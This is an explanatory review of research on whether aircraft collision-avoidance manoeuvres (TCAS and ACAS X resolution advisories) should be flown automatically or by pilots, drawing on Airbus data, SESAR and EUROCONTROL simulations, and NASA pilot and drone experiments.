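Airbus developed a function called AP/FD (autopilot/flight director) TCAS that lets the aircraft fly the RA itself. Paule Botargues, the engineer in charge of it, explained why in the air-safety magazine HindSight (2008). Some crews responded late, overreacted or went the wrong way, and Airbus traced this to the surprise and stress of the RA. The standard procedure added to the stress. Pilots had to switch off the autopilot and the flight director, whose bars show where to steer, and fly by the vertical speed indicator. They rarely flew that way otherwise.

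With the new function, a traffic advisory arms a special TCAS mode and an RA engages it. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft changes its vertical speed without the pilot acting. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to do, and its bars reappear if the crew had switched them off. Whether the same aircraft has automatic or operator initiation therefore depends on whether the autopilot is on.

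The autopilot targets a vertical speed 200 feet per minute greater than a climb or descend RA requires. Airbus found in trials that pilots could misread the display if the needle sat exactly on the edge of the green zone, so the margin helps the crew see that the manoeuvre is working. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft returns towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the RA by hand.

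Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, across more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is a manufacturer's figure for two aircraft types, but it suggests that most crews accept automatic initiation when they have it.

Every A350 and A380 has the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. According to the SKYbrary article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, it was enabled on only 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family in September 2021. Both shares have probably risen since, because new aircraft come with it. Airbus also found older aircraft that had all the necessary equipment but no automatic response, because their airlines had never activated the function.

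### The SESAR study

SESAR is the European Union's research programme for air traffic management. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) estimates what would happen if TCAS aircraft of all makes could follow their RAs automatically. The engineers simulated European encounters and varied the manoeuvre's delay and acceleration, the share of aircraft with the automatic function, and the share of crews who let it work.

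In the reference case, pilots flew RAs by hand with the standard response, except for the 20% who ignored them. The engineers set this share at 30% below 5,000 feet and 10% above. The risk ratio was 32.3%. The table shows the results for automatic responses at 0.25 g.

| Delay | All aircraft automatic, 20% of crews still refuse | All aircraft automatic, no crew refuses | Half automatic, 20% of crews still refuse | Half automatic, no crew in that half refuses |
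|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% | 31.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 22.6% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% | 35.1% | 27.0% |

If every aircraft responds automatically after 3 seconds and no crew stops it, the risk ratio falls from 32.3% to 11.6%. If the crews who ignored RAs when the response was manual also stop the autopilot from following them, the ratio falls only to 30.3%. This 2-point reduction comes from the faster and more precise response. The other 18.7 points come from aircraft manoeuvring in encounters where their crews would have done nothing.

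That split depends on the order of the steps. The alternative is to have every pilot obey by hand first, then replace the pilots with autopilots. SESAR's closest case to full manual obedience is the 5-second automatic response with no refusals, at 15.5%. It matches the standard pilot's first reaction but follows later changes in the RA more slowly. In this order, coverage accounts for about 17 points and speed for about 4. Coverage still matters far more, but speed contributes about twice as much as before, because a quick response helps only in encounters where there is a response.

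Simulating pilots more realistically doesn't change the result much. When the engineers replaced the standard pilots with typical ones, and still had 20% ignore the RA, the reference ratio rose only from 32.3% to 33.2%. In this model, ignoring RAs raises the ratio many times more than responding to them imperfectly.

A slow automatic response can be worse than a human one. With a 7-second delay and the same 20% of crews refusing, the ratio was 38.6%, well above the reference. This was partly because the simulated autopilot took 7 seconds to react to every RA, including urgent reversals, to which the standard pilot reacts in 2.5 seconds. At this delay, a half-equipped fleet did better than a fully equipped one because pilots in the other half still reacted quickly. But when no crew refused the 7-second response, the ratio fell to 22.9%, much better than with a 3-second response that a fifth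 of crews refused.

Increasing the response time from 3 to 4 seconds reduces protection by about 0.9 points if every crew complies. By a straight-line estimate, one more crew in a hundred refusing has about the same effect. A manufacturer that cut the response time by a second but annoyed 2% of crews into disconnecting the system would therefore make it less safe.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking recommended a delay of no more than 4 seconds. Its later summary, *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS*, states that automatic responses improve safety whatever the rates of equipage and compliance, but omits the time limit. The 7-second results show that the claim is wrong without that limit.

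These simulated delays are not quite reaction times. According to the companion requirements, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, the simulated aircraft jumps to its full acceleration after the delay, whereas a real autopilot starts at once and builds up gradually. An autopilot that starts immediately and adds 0.03 g every second reaches 1,500 feet per minute after about 7.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the standard pilot. An autopilot meets the requirement if it moves the aircraft at least as far as one of the acceptable simulated responses, such as 0.20 g after a 4-second delay.

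### Whether crews would let the automation work

The best results assume that the autopilot is on and that nobody stops it. The SESAR engineers considered it cautious to assume that 20% of crews still would. On an ordinary aircraft, a pilot can ignore an RA by doing nothing, but on one with automatic responses the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot or choose another mode. Under management by exception, the aircraft therefore follows the RA if the pilot does nothing.

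In the Airbus figures, the autopilot did not stay on in 9% of RAs. If the crews had refused the manoeuvre in all of those cases, linear interpolation between SESAR's two 3-second results would put the risk ratio for real crews at roughly 20%. The real figure could be lower, because a pilot who disconnects the autopilot may still fly the RA by hand, or higher in a fleet whose crews trust the function less.

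The requirements forbid crews to switch off the automatic response in advance while leaving TCAS in its normal mode. A crew that doesn't intend to follow RAs must select TA-ONLY instead, because the two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres. If one aircraft's TCAS coordinates a descent but its crew doesn't descend, the other aircraft's escape manoeuvre relies on a descent that never happens. TA-ONLY mode avoids this because TCAS doesn't coordinate a manoeuvre for that crew to fly.

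Some crews might also interfere because the aircraft seems to be responding badly. Near its maximum altitude, an airliner may be unable to climb at the 1,500 feet per minute that TCAS expects. The SESAR Joint Undertaking compared two remedies in a handful of simulated encounters and found that letting the aircraft climb as well as it could worked better than blocking the "Climb" RA. In one encounter, where the other aircraft ignored its RAs, a weak climb at 1,000 feet per minute still gave about 330 feet of separation. With the climb blocked, the separation was zero. The engineers therefore wanted the automatic response to stay engaged even if it fell short of the target, and wanted pilots trained not to take over and fly the other way when they saw this happen.

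### Using the saved time to warn later

SESAR also simulated a version of TCAS that issued its RAs 3 seconds later than usual, with an autopilot that responded after 2 seconds. The manoeuvre therefore began 5 seconds after the normal time of the RA, when a standard pilot would also have begun it.

The risk ratio nevertheless fell by 60% from the reference case, to about 13%, with every aircraft equipped and every crew compliant. Since the first manoeuvre began no earlier than a good pilot's, most of this gain must come from the crews who would otherwise have done nothing. The automatic response to the normal, earlier RA was slightly safer, at 11.6% with a 3-second delay, but the later RA had other advantages:

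- 7% fewer aircraft received an RA
- 13% fewer received one that sent them through the other aircraft's altitude
- 19% fewer received one that reversed their existing climb or descent
- 41% fewer received a complicated sequence of changing RAs.

The first three of these figures barely changed in the other scenarios with normal RA timing. Many of the alarms that disappeared came from routine level-offs 1,000 feet from another aircraft.

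Waiting also caused a near-collision. In one simulated encounter, an aircraft that received its RA at the normal time descended and passed 1,200 feet from the other. When the RA came 3 seconds later, the vertical gap had shrunk enough that TCAS selected a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. The other aircraft then began to climb too, and they passed 50 feet apart. The engineers judged this geometry to be rare. Later information is better on average but not in every encounter, because the intruder can change course just after TCAS selects a maneuver.

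Automation can also act before an RA is issued. Airbus offers a function that reduces the rate of climb or descent when a traffic advisory sounds shortly before the aircraft levels off. In SESAR's simulations, a control law of this kind made an RA about 30 times less likely in such encounters. The pilot could do the same by hand, but would have to remember to do it each time.

### How risk rises when pilots do not respond

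Better avoidance software can also reduce the harm from unresponsive pilots without taking the decision away from them. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the airliner version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The new system was 16–24% safer when pilots followed their RAs and about 47% safer when one pilot did not, even though the unresponsive aircraft still did nothing to avoid the collision. It also issued about 60% fewer RAs, which should help pilots take the remaining ones seriously.

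Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, examined what happens when a system gives the pilot more instructions to follow. Operators of future air taxis want their aircraft to stay on narrow, approved routes, so some have suggested avoiding collisions by speeding up or slowing down. Used alone, speed changes had risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as those of climbs, descents or turns, and could only delay a head-on collision. Adding speed changes to another kind of manoeuvre was slightly safer than using that manoeuvre alone, provided that the aircraft carried out all the instructions.

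They then modelled a pilot who might follow some instructions and ignore others. They fixed the probability q that the pilot ignores every instruction, and assumed that the pilot decides about each kind independently. With n kinds of instruction, the chance of ignoring each kind is q^(1/n). If q is 10%, this chance is 32% with two kinds and 46% with three.

The overall collision risk is the average of the simulated risks for each combination of instructions the pilot might follow, weighted by how often the pilot follows that combination. Katz and colleagues give the figures for q = 10%. The figures in the other rows of the table come from applying their formula to the same simulated risks.

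| Chance that the pilot ignores everything | Near-collisions per million encounters, climb/descend and turn instructions | The same with speed instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 14 |
| 1% | 53 | 99 |
| 5% | 178 | 287 |
| 10% | 331 | 477 |
| 20% | 632 | 813 |

With two kinds of instruction, risk rises about twentyfold as non-response goes from zero to 10%. At 10%, about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from encounters in which the pilot does nothing, and improving the manoeuvres can't reduce that part.

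Speed instructions reduce risk when the aircraft carries out every instruction, but increase it once pilots ignore all instructions in as few as one encounter in 10,000. A pilot who is busy changing speed may neglect the climb that would have avoided the collision. The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that pilots respond to each instruction independently, which may not be realistic, since a pilot who notices three instructions might reliably pick the most important one. Even so, the result shows why the best set of manoeuvres can differ between automatic and operator initiation, as an autopilot can climb, turn and slow down together, while a pilot may do better with a single clear command.

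### What the encounter models take as given

In all these studies, the researchers chose the share of pilots who respond. Simulation can show how much protection is lost when pilots don't respond, but not how often that happens or whether crews will disconnect an automatic system after a few unnecessary manoeuvres. SESAR's 19 points for coverage would shrink if fewer than 20% of pilots ignored RAs in practice, but service records suggest that incorrect responses of various kinds are more common than that.

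TCAS version 7.1 corrected two faults in the previous version, only one of which was found by simulation. In early 2000, European researchers found through modelling that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an RA when the situation changed. This fault later played a part in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Monitoring of real flights revealed the other fault, which was that pilots misunderstood the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and a surprising number changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. A simulation with a standard pilot model could not have revealed this, because the modelled pilot is assumed to interpret every instruction correctly.

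Most encounter models also contain only two aircraft. An aircraft that climbs away from one threat could meet another, and automatic responses would make such climbs more common. Espindle and colleagues checked the change to version 7.1 for this problem by recreating real encounters around Boston, including other nearby aircraft. They could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded encounters, but found no extra RAs involving a third aircraft.

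The traffic in the models also comes from the past. EUROCONTROL used radar data from 2015 and 2016 plus one day in 2018, and recommended monitoring ACAS X in service because future traffic may hold unknown risks. It had simulated the system's decisions over billions of flight hours, but validation of the part that tracks other aircraft used only tens of thousands of hours, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent tracking bugs in TCAS equipment that took more than a year to find and correct, despite careful testing. A pilot might notice that an RA makes no sense because the tracker is wrong, but an autopilot linked to the same tracker would follow it.

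### How long a drone can wait for its pilot

A remote pilot's command may arrive later than any response in the SESAR study, because the radio link can add up to 10 seconds to the pilot's thinking time. An uncrewed aircraft could avoid this delay by always acting on its own, but that would exclude the pilot even when there is plenty of time. In Tabassum and Bai's (2021) *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, the aircraft instead estimates how long it can safely wait for the pilot's command.

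They described the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Six numbers define the state: the other aircraft's position relative to the drone in two horizontal directions, the difference in altitude, the relative vertical speed, and the other aircraft's speed and heading. Each second, the other aircraft may randomly turn, change speed, or change its rate of climb. The drone has two actions, to wait or to evade. Evading always earns a reward of zero and ends the process. Waiting for one second earns:

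1 − min(1,220 ÷ horizontal miss distance, 122 ÷ vertical separation)

Both distances are in metres, and the horizontal one is a prediction for the closest approach. Waiting earns 0.5 if the horizontal distance is 2,440 metres and the vertical distance is 244 metres, but −1 if they are 610 and 61 metres, so evading is better in the second case. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two fractions, waiting loses its value only when the aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, so an intruder 61 metres above the drone is harmless if it will pass well to one side.

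For every state, the computer finds the action with the best expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less. It then follows the possible paths from each state to a "loss of well clear", when the aircraft come closer than a safety margin much wider than the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. The wait time for a state is the average time these paths take, weighted by their probabilities. The drone can carry a map of all the wait times on board. Most are between 5 and 10 seconds, and they are shorter for head-on encounters than for overtaking ones.

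Because the map averages over possible paths, it can hide danger. If half the paths lead to trouble in 2 seconds and half in 10, the map shows 6. Tabassum and Bai therefore added a separate check, a projection of the encounter. The drone waits only if the map allows at least 4 seconds and the projection shows no loss of well clear within a set period. Otherwise the onboard computer takes over.

When a late command arrives, the drone carries it out if the command is still safe. If not, the computer looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot wanted. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, so a pilot who asked for a left turn might get a right turn but not a climb. If that also fails, it uses any safe manoeuvre.

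Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters with each of five set-ups. The table compares two set-ups in which the radio delay varied randomly around 5 seconds.

| | Computer acts whenever the pilot's command is missing | Drone uses the wait-time map |
|---|---|---|
| Times the computer took control because no command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
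| Times the computer overrode an available command | 7,564 | 0 |
| Unsafe commands blended with the computer's choice | 0 | 68,019 |

Across the three set-ups in which the drones waited, about 84% of the blended manoeuvres kept both the plane and the direction the pilot had chosen. The waiting drones also strayed no further from their planned routes.

The effect on safety is less clear. Fewer encounters involved a loss of well clear with the map, but the share of recorded moments spent in that condition rose by about a fifth, from 0.016% to 0.019%. Tabassum and Bai divide these shares by the total hours simulated and class both results as "remote" on an FAA scale of risk per flight hour. The result isn't a true hourly rate, because running the same simulation for longer would make it smaller. The data are better read as showing brief, mild breaches in both set-ups, with slightly more flight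 time spent in breach when the drone waited.

None of the runs ended in a near mid-air collision. With 10,000 encounters, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so the experiment can't show which set-up has the lower collision risk.

The simulation also cannot show whether the extra pilot involvement is worthwhile. The simulated pilot's reactions varied as people's do, but it chose its manoeuvres using DAIDALUS, which is avoidance software. A real pilot might know that the other aircraft is about to land, or might misread the display and turn towards it. The simulated pilot could do neither, so its commands involved no human judgement that could justify waiting for them.

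## What experiments with pilots and remote pilots show

Experiments with real pilots can measure how quickly pilots respond and how often they refuse, which researchers had to assume in the simulations. NASA has run most of the recent experiments, chiefly on two members of the ACAS X family, ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft and ACAS Xr for helicopters and the electric air taxis now in development. Each experiment had only 2 to 16 pilots, who usually knew that another aircraft was coming. The experiments are therefore better for learning why pilots hesitate or refuse than for estimating how often they would do so on an ordinary flight.

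### Two alerts, about a minute apart

ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr can alert the pilot in two stages. According to Smith and colleagues, the first alert comes about 90 seconds before closest approach. Yellow bands on the display mark the headings and vertical speeds that would bring the aircraft too close together, and the pilot chooses a manoeuvre outside them to stay "well clear", which roughly means 4,000 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with about 35 seconds to spare. The second alert, about 30 seconds before closest approach, is a resolution advisory (RA). TCAS commands only climbs and descents, but ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr can also command a turn, or a turn and a climb together.

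The technical standards let manufacturers automate the response to an RA but assume a pilot will always respond to the first alert by hand. An RA specifies one manoeuvre, so an autopilot can fly it without further decisions. The yellow bands leave several manoeuvres open, and the best one may depend on information the software doesn't have, such as a controller's plans.

The first alert also gives the pilot time to ask a controller for approval. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of ACAS Xu* describes a NASA simulation in which 16 active drone pilots flew the system while retired controllers managed the airspace. The pilots needed a controller's approval before leaving their route. They took about 18 seconds to respond to the first alert, according to a comparison Smith and colleagues make with their own results. If the two alerts are 60 seconds apart, that leaves 42 seconds before an RA. If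 the pilots took as long to respond to an RA, they would have only 12 seconds left before closest approach. Despite the delay at the first stage, they stayed well clear in about 95% of cases.

### What one second is worth

The fullest comparison of automatic and operator initiation is the 2023 experiment by Smith and colleagues. Twelve helicopter pilots flew a simulated air taxi at 120 knots over the San Francisco Bay Area, with 10 encounters in each of three conditions. In one condition, the pilots followed the resolution advisories (RAs) by hand, and in another, the aircraft followed them automatically but the pilots could take over. The researchers told pilots in these two conditions to ignore the first alert, because otherwise they would have maneuvered early and prevented most of the RAs.

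| | Pilot flies the RA | Aircraft flies the RA |
|---|---|---|
| Start of manoeuvre | 2.05 seconds on average | Within 1 second |
| Near mid-air collisions | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Encounters that lost well clear | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Average change of altitude | 606 feet | 631 feet |
| Average change of heading | 95° | 83° |
| Average length of a turn manoeuvre | 32 seconds | 37 seconds |
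| RAs that the pilot went against | 8 | 9 |

The autopilot responded sooner than the pilots, but this made no visible difference. At the climb rate ACAS Xr expected in this experiment, 1,000 feet per minute, one extra second of climbing adds only about 17 feet of separation. The pilots also made up some of the time by turning faster than the autopilot, which ended the alert sooner but led the software to command larger turns.

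The experiment shows that alert, practised pilots can respond almost as quickly as the automatic system. But 120 encounters are too few to establish that the two modes are equally safe, because seeing no near mid-air collisions in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

Smith and colleagues warn that these are probably the fastest responses one could reasonably expect with such controls. The pilots received one RA after another, with no wind, no other traffic and no controller to talk to. They also complied with more than 90% of the RAs. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classed only 38% of RAs in airline service as followed.

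In the third condition, the pilots responded to the first alert, taking 3.9 seconds on average. Only 23 of the 120 encounters then led to an RA, and only 9 lost well clear. Maneuvering up to a minute earlier helped far more than starting an RA one second earlier. An aircraft that flies its own RAs could therefore be less safe if its pilot starts to ignore the first alert, expecting the automation to handle the second. The experiment didn't test this, since the pilots in the automatic condition had instructions to wait.

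Seven of the 12 pilots preferred the automatic RAs, a narrow majority given that the automation worked perfectly throughout the experiment. Pilots rated their workload as low in every condition, so the automation could not have reduced it much.

### Why pilots overrule an RA

The pilots disengaged the automatic manoeuvre in 8 of 120 encounters (7%), most often because they were close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data and could command a descent towards a hill. Across all three conditions, the pilots went against 20 RAs. In half of them, they were levelling off or climbing because a "Descend" RA had brought them too low. In other cases, they thought they had already turned far enough, or that a climb or descent would work better than a turn. They went against RAs about equally often whether they or the system was flying, which suggests that they objected to the manoeuvres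 rather than to the automation.

Terrain caused more trouble in a follow-up by Rorie, Smith and colleagues, *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*. Six helicopter pilots flew every manoeuvre by hand in a motion simulator, and some encounters began close to a hover. One configuration of ACAS Xr blocked "Descend" resolution advisories (RAs) below 750 feet, and pilots went against 13% of its RAs in the hover encounters. The other treated the ground as another obstacle, with a smaller margin, and pilots went against more than 40% of its RAs, always because they would not keep descending.

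An automatic response would have kept descending until the pilot stopped it. The software may have been right that there was enough room, but a pilot who can't check this in a few seconds has good reason to stop the descent. None of the hover encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, so the refusals did no measurable harm.

The results were worse on approach to landing, where each configuration had two near mid-air collisions in 60 encounters. In one configuration, the pilots had switched RAs off, as the procedure required, and took an average of 23 seconds to act on a traffic advisory. In the other, they responded to RAs in under 3 seconds. Four events are too few to compare the two configurations, but they show that responding quickly doesn't always prevent a near mid-air collision.

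Airline pilots have refused RAs for other reasons. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had airline pilots fly simulated arrivals in busy, controller-directed traffic at Dallas–Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of each RA's duration, but they complied from start to finish in only 68% of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots in the other 32% departed from the RA for about a tenth of its duration on average, or 3 seconds of a 30-second RA. Levelling off 3 seconds early might do little harm, but flying the wrong way for the first 3 seconds could be dangerous.

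Pritchett and Fleming found that letting the autopilot fly the RA increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs. In a crossing climb, the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude, which can look to the pilot like flying straight at it. One possible reason is that a pilot flying by hand can begin the climb cautiously and watch what happens, whereas a pilot who doubts the autopilot has to disconnect it. Training improved compliance in these experiments, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

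*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots in an earlier simulator study let the autopilot fly the RA in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and a controller was telling them to do otherwise. If pilots in the SESAR simulations had refused automatic responses in the other 17% of cases, straight-line interpolation puts the risk ratio at about 27–28%. That would remove most of the benefit of automatic responses, since the ratio with manual responses was 32.3%.

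That estimate is rough, because an experiment with awkward encounters may produce more refusals than ordinary flying, where Airbus crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. The kind of encounter matters as much as the average refusal rate. A 17% rate does little harm if pilots mostly refuse needless manoeuvres, but it does more harm than the average suggests if they mostly refuse crossing climbs in real conflicts, because the other aircraft may be descending on the assumption that theirs will climb.

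*Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports that pilots disengaged the automatic response in some of the same situations in which pilots had historically failed to follow advisories manually. Automatic initiation helps a pilot who is slow, surprised or looking elsewhere much more than one who thinks the manoeuvre is wrong and can stop it. Simulations that use one non-response rate for both kinds of pilot will overestimate the benefit of automation if many of those pilots are deliberately refusing.

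### When the automatic response does nothing

The automation worked in most of these experiments, but Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019) deliberately made it fail in the one reported in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*. Five active-duty drone pilots each flew four 45-minute trials, one by hand and three with different amounts of automation. Each trial included horizontal, vertical and combined resolution advisories. Once in each automated trial, the display showed that automatic avoidance had engaged, but the aircraft carried on as before and no alarm sounded. The pilot had to notice this, disengage the automation and enter the manoeuvre by hand.

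In *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*, Sadler (2019) predicted in the study plan that pilots would be relatively slow to notice a failure. They took 6.5 seconds longer to begin responding than when flying by hand.

| Time after the RA | Pilot flying by hand | Automatic response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot begins to respond | 2.2 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Aircraft begins to respond | 6.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

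Pilots dealing with the failure were also slower after they noticed it. They took about 6 seconds from their first response before the aircraft began to move, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots flying by hand. To keep pilots from contradicting an RA by accident, the software didn't let them change the manoeuvre while automation was engaged. They had to click "Disengage" first, which four of the five found too cumbersome. In the 2023 experiment, pilots could take over just by moving the stick.

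Suppose the automation starts the manoeuvre in 1 second when it works. With these figures, the aircraft would start sooner on average than under manual control unless the automation failed in more than about 37% of RAs. But the average doesn't show how serious the failures are. At low altitude, TCAS may give only 15 seconds' warning, so an aircraft that begins to respond after 14.9 seconds has almost no time to manoeuvre. With 30 seconds' warning, the pilot still has half the time left, enough to gain about 250 feet at 1,000 feet per minute. The operator's usefulness as a backup therefore depends heavily on how early the alert comes.

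These delays could be longer in service. The pilots had no other traffic or secondary tasks, and because the system failed in every automated trial, they had more reason to watch for failures than a pilot who has seen it work for years. All five wanted a clearer warning of failure, which would be easy to provide when the computer can detect the fault. But if the computer wrongly registers the aircraft as manoeuvring, the same error could also prevent the warning.

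The pilots still considered the automation useful. *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (Sadler, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) reports that three of the five were very comfortable with automatic avoidance, while two rated their comfort as low.

Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes an unplanned failure during flight tests that NASA, the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the US defence research agency DARPA ran over Long Island Sound in October 2023. Two NASA test pilots took turns in a helicopter with ACAS Xr, with a Sikorsky safety pilot beside them, and met a second helicopter in 33 scripted encounters. In about a dozen, the aircraft flew the RA automatically. In one of these, it kept turning after ACAS Xr had cancelled the turn. The pilot caught the fault as it happened, though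 it was probably easier to notice than a failure to start turning would have been. Engineers soon identified a fix.

The test pilots never overrode an RA, though they considered the guidance unacceptable in three encounters. In one, the helicopter turned through 122 degrees and ended up flying in the same direction as the other aircraft. In the other two, a "Climb" RA changed to "Level off" and then back to "Climb" within seconds. Rorie and Smith suggest that the pilots followed the guidance partly because they could see the other helicopter and knew they were in a controlled test. The encounters also took place well above the ground, which removed the most common reason for refusing an RA. The absence of overrides is therefore weak evidence of what a pilot would do near a hillside at night.

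### Remote pilots and their controls

Much of the delay in remote pilots' responses comes from the equipment. In the 2019 failure study, pilots flying by hand spent about 4 of the 6 seconds entering the manoeuvre.

In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern compared several ways of controlling a simulated drone in the busy airspace around Los Angeles. Six licensed pilots, none of whom had flown drones, responded to TCAS resolution advisories (RAs) while following a mission route and talking to controllers.

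| How the pilot responded | Average response time | RAs followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the next point on the route | 10.8 seconds | 74% |
| Used a quick altitude setting | 12.2 seconds | 64% |
| Clicked "Accept" or "Reject" on a proposed change | 3.5 seconds | 90% |

The quick altitude setting was meant to save time but produced the slowest responses. Pilots thought both manual methods took too long, and with the quick setting they started 42% of their responses before the resolution advisory (RA) arrived. Some failures to comply were simple mistakes, such as entering the wrong altitude, that an automatic response would prevent.

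The third method was management by exception. If the pilot did nothing for 5 seconds, the drone changed altitude by itself. Pilots clicked a button in 96% of cases, and the drone acted by itself in the other 4%, after the 5-second wait. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the pilot a prepared manoeuvre and one button to press. In a fourth condition, the drone changed altitude without waiting for the pilot.

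NASA found the same problem with ACAS Xu. In another part of the 2019 study, five pilots with TCAS experience took 4.5 seconds to enter a vertical manoeuvre, 7.4 seconds to enter a turn, and more than 9 seconds to enter both. They met the 5-second target only for vertical RAs and missed the 2.5-second target for every kind of follow-up RA. Rorie and colleagues then added a feature that filled in the commanded heading or altitude automatically. In the simulation that followed, 16 drone pilots responded to RAs less than a second more slowly than the 2023 helicopter pilots did with a stick.

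Better controls therefore save several seconds without automating the decision. They can't remove the radio delay, which Kenny and Fern put at up to 2 seconds for a satellite link, or help a pilot who is too busy to notice the alert. In the 2023 flight tests, pilots took an average of 2 seconds to respond to RAs at cruising speed but nearly 7 at low speed, when they were also setting up the encounter by hand and had to accelerate as well as manoeuvre. One pilot missed a first-stage alert entirely. Each average comes from only two or three responses, but they show how much workload can slow even a trained test pilot aboard the aircraft.

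### Getting back on course

Pilots had more trouble with the automatic return to course than with the automatic escape. In the 2023 experiment, they disengaged the return in 14 of 120 encounters (12%). The autopilot sometimes tried to rejoin the route by continuing its turn through a full circle, which could put the aircraft back on a collision course with the traffic it had just avoided. The pilots also rated the return as somewhat riskier and less effective than the escape.

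ACAS Xr specifies how to carry out an escape manoeuvre, but it doesn't indicate whether a route back is free of conflicts. Pilots can also misjudge this. In the 2023 experiment, the pilot had tried to return too soon in all four encounters that involved an especially serious loss of well clear.

The decision to return may also involve a controller. In the 2019 study, pilots took 4 to 8 seconds to notice that the conflict was over and contact air traffic control. The automatic return started as soon as the conflict ended, so the aircraft could be turning before its pilot had contacted the controller. The pilots asked for a more predictable return, and Rorie and colleagues suggested having the aircraft wait for the pilot's approval.

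Pritchett found a related problem in airliners. After an automatic RA, pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using and what speed or altitude instructions from the controller the manoeuvre had effectively erased. According to the 2016 article, the modes the autopilot falls back on after an RA also may not suit the aircraft's clearance. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and flies the RA by hand also has to reset the autopilot, but knows that it is off.

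The best mode can therefore change within one encounter. Waiting for the pilot's consent can be too slow before an escape, but before the return it usually adds only a few seconds of flying off course and gives the pilot a chance to check with the controller. The computer can still block an early return, which would guard against the mistake behind the four serious cases.

*Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018), which reviewed the requirements for NASA, found that manufacturers had done little work on automatic returns to course. Of the five companies interviewed, two had automatic avoidance and one was developing an automatic return. The companies complained that existing standards gave them too few performance figures to design to.

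### When the radio link fails

During a lost link, an automatic response is the only way a drone can follow an RA, however good its pilot and controls are.

Losing the link also removes most of the safeguards in these experiments. Scheff divides automatic avoidance into six functions, and four of them involve the remote pilot: warning the pilot, allowing time to intervene, letting the pilot monitor the manoeuvre, and reporting when it is complete. Without a link, the system can only receive the RA and send commands to the flight controls.

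In 7% of the automatic encounters in 2023, the pilot took over, usually because of terrain missing from the software's data. A drone without a link would have continued its descent. The silent failures in the 2019 study would also have gone uncorrected on such a drone, because nobody could have entered the missing manoeuvre. Terrain data and a way to detect failed manoeuvres therefore matter more on a drone that may lose its link than on an aircraft with a pilot aboard.

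The drone also needs a different rule for returning to course, one that works without approval. If it waits for approval that can't arrive, it will keep flying in whatever direction the escape maneuver left it. The controller has to know the return procedure in advance, because the pilot can't change the drone's path to suit other traffic.

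## What experiments with drivers and other supervisors show

NASA found that pilots respond slowly when an automatic escape silently fails, but it tested only five people. Many more experiments on drivers, plant operators and others who supervise machines show how far the problem extends and how long people need to take back control.

### The lumberjack effect

When a machine does more of a task, the task usually goes better while the machine works, but people cope worse when it stops. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The idea extends Bainbridge's argument from whether a task is automated to how much of it is.

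In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch's team used to test the idea. For each experiment, the team ranked the designs from least to most automated and ranked people's results with each design. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

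| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Operators' own rating of their workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently performance rises or falls, but not by how much. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect slight delays or disasters. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students as participants.

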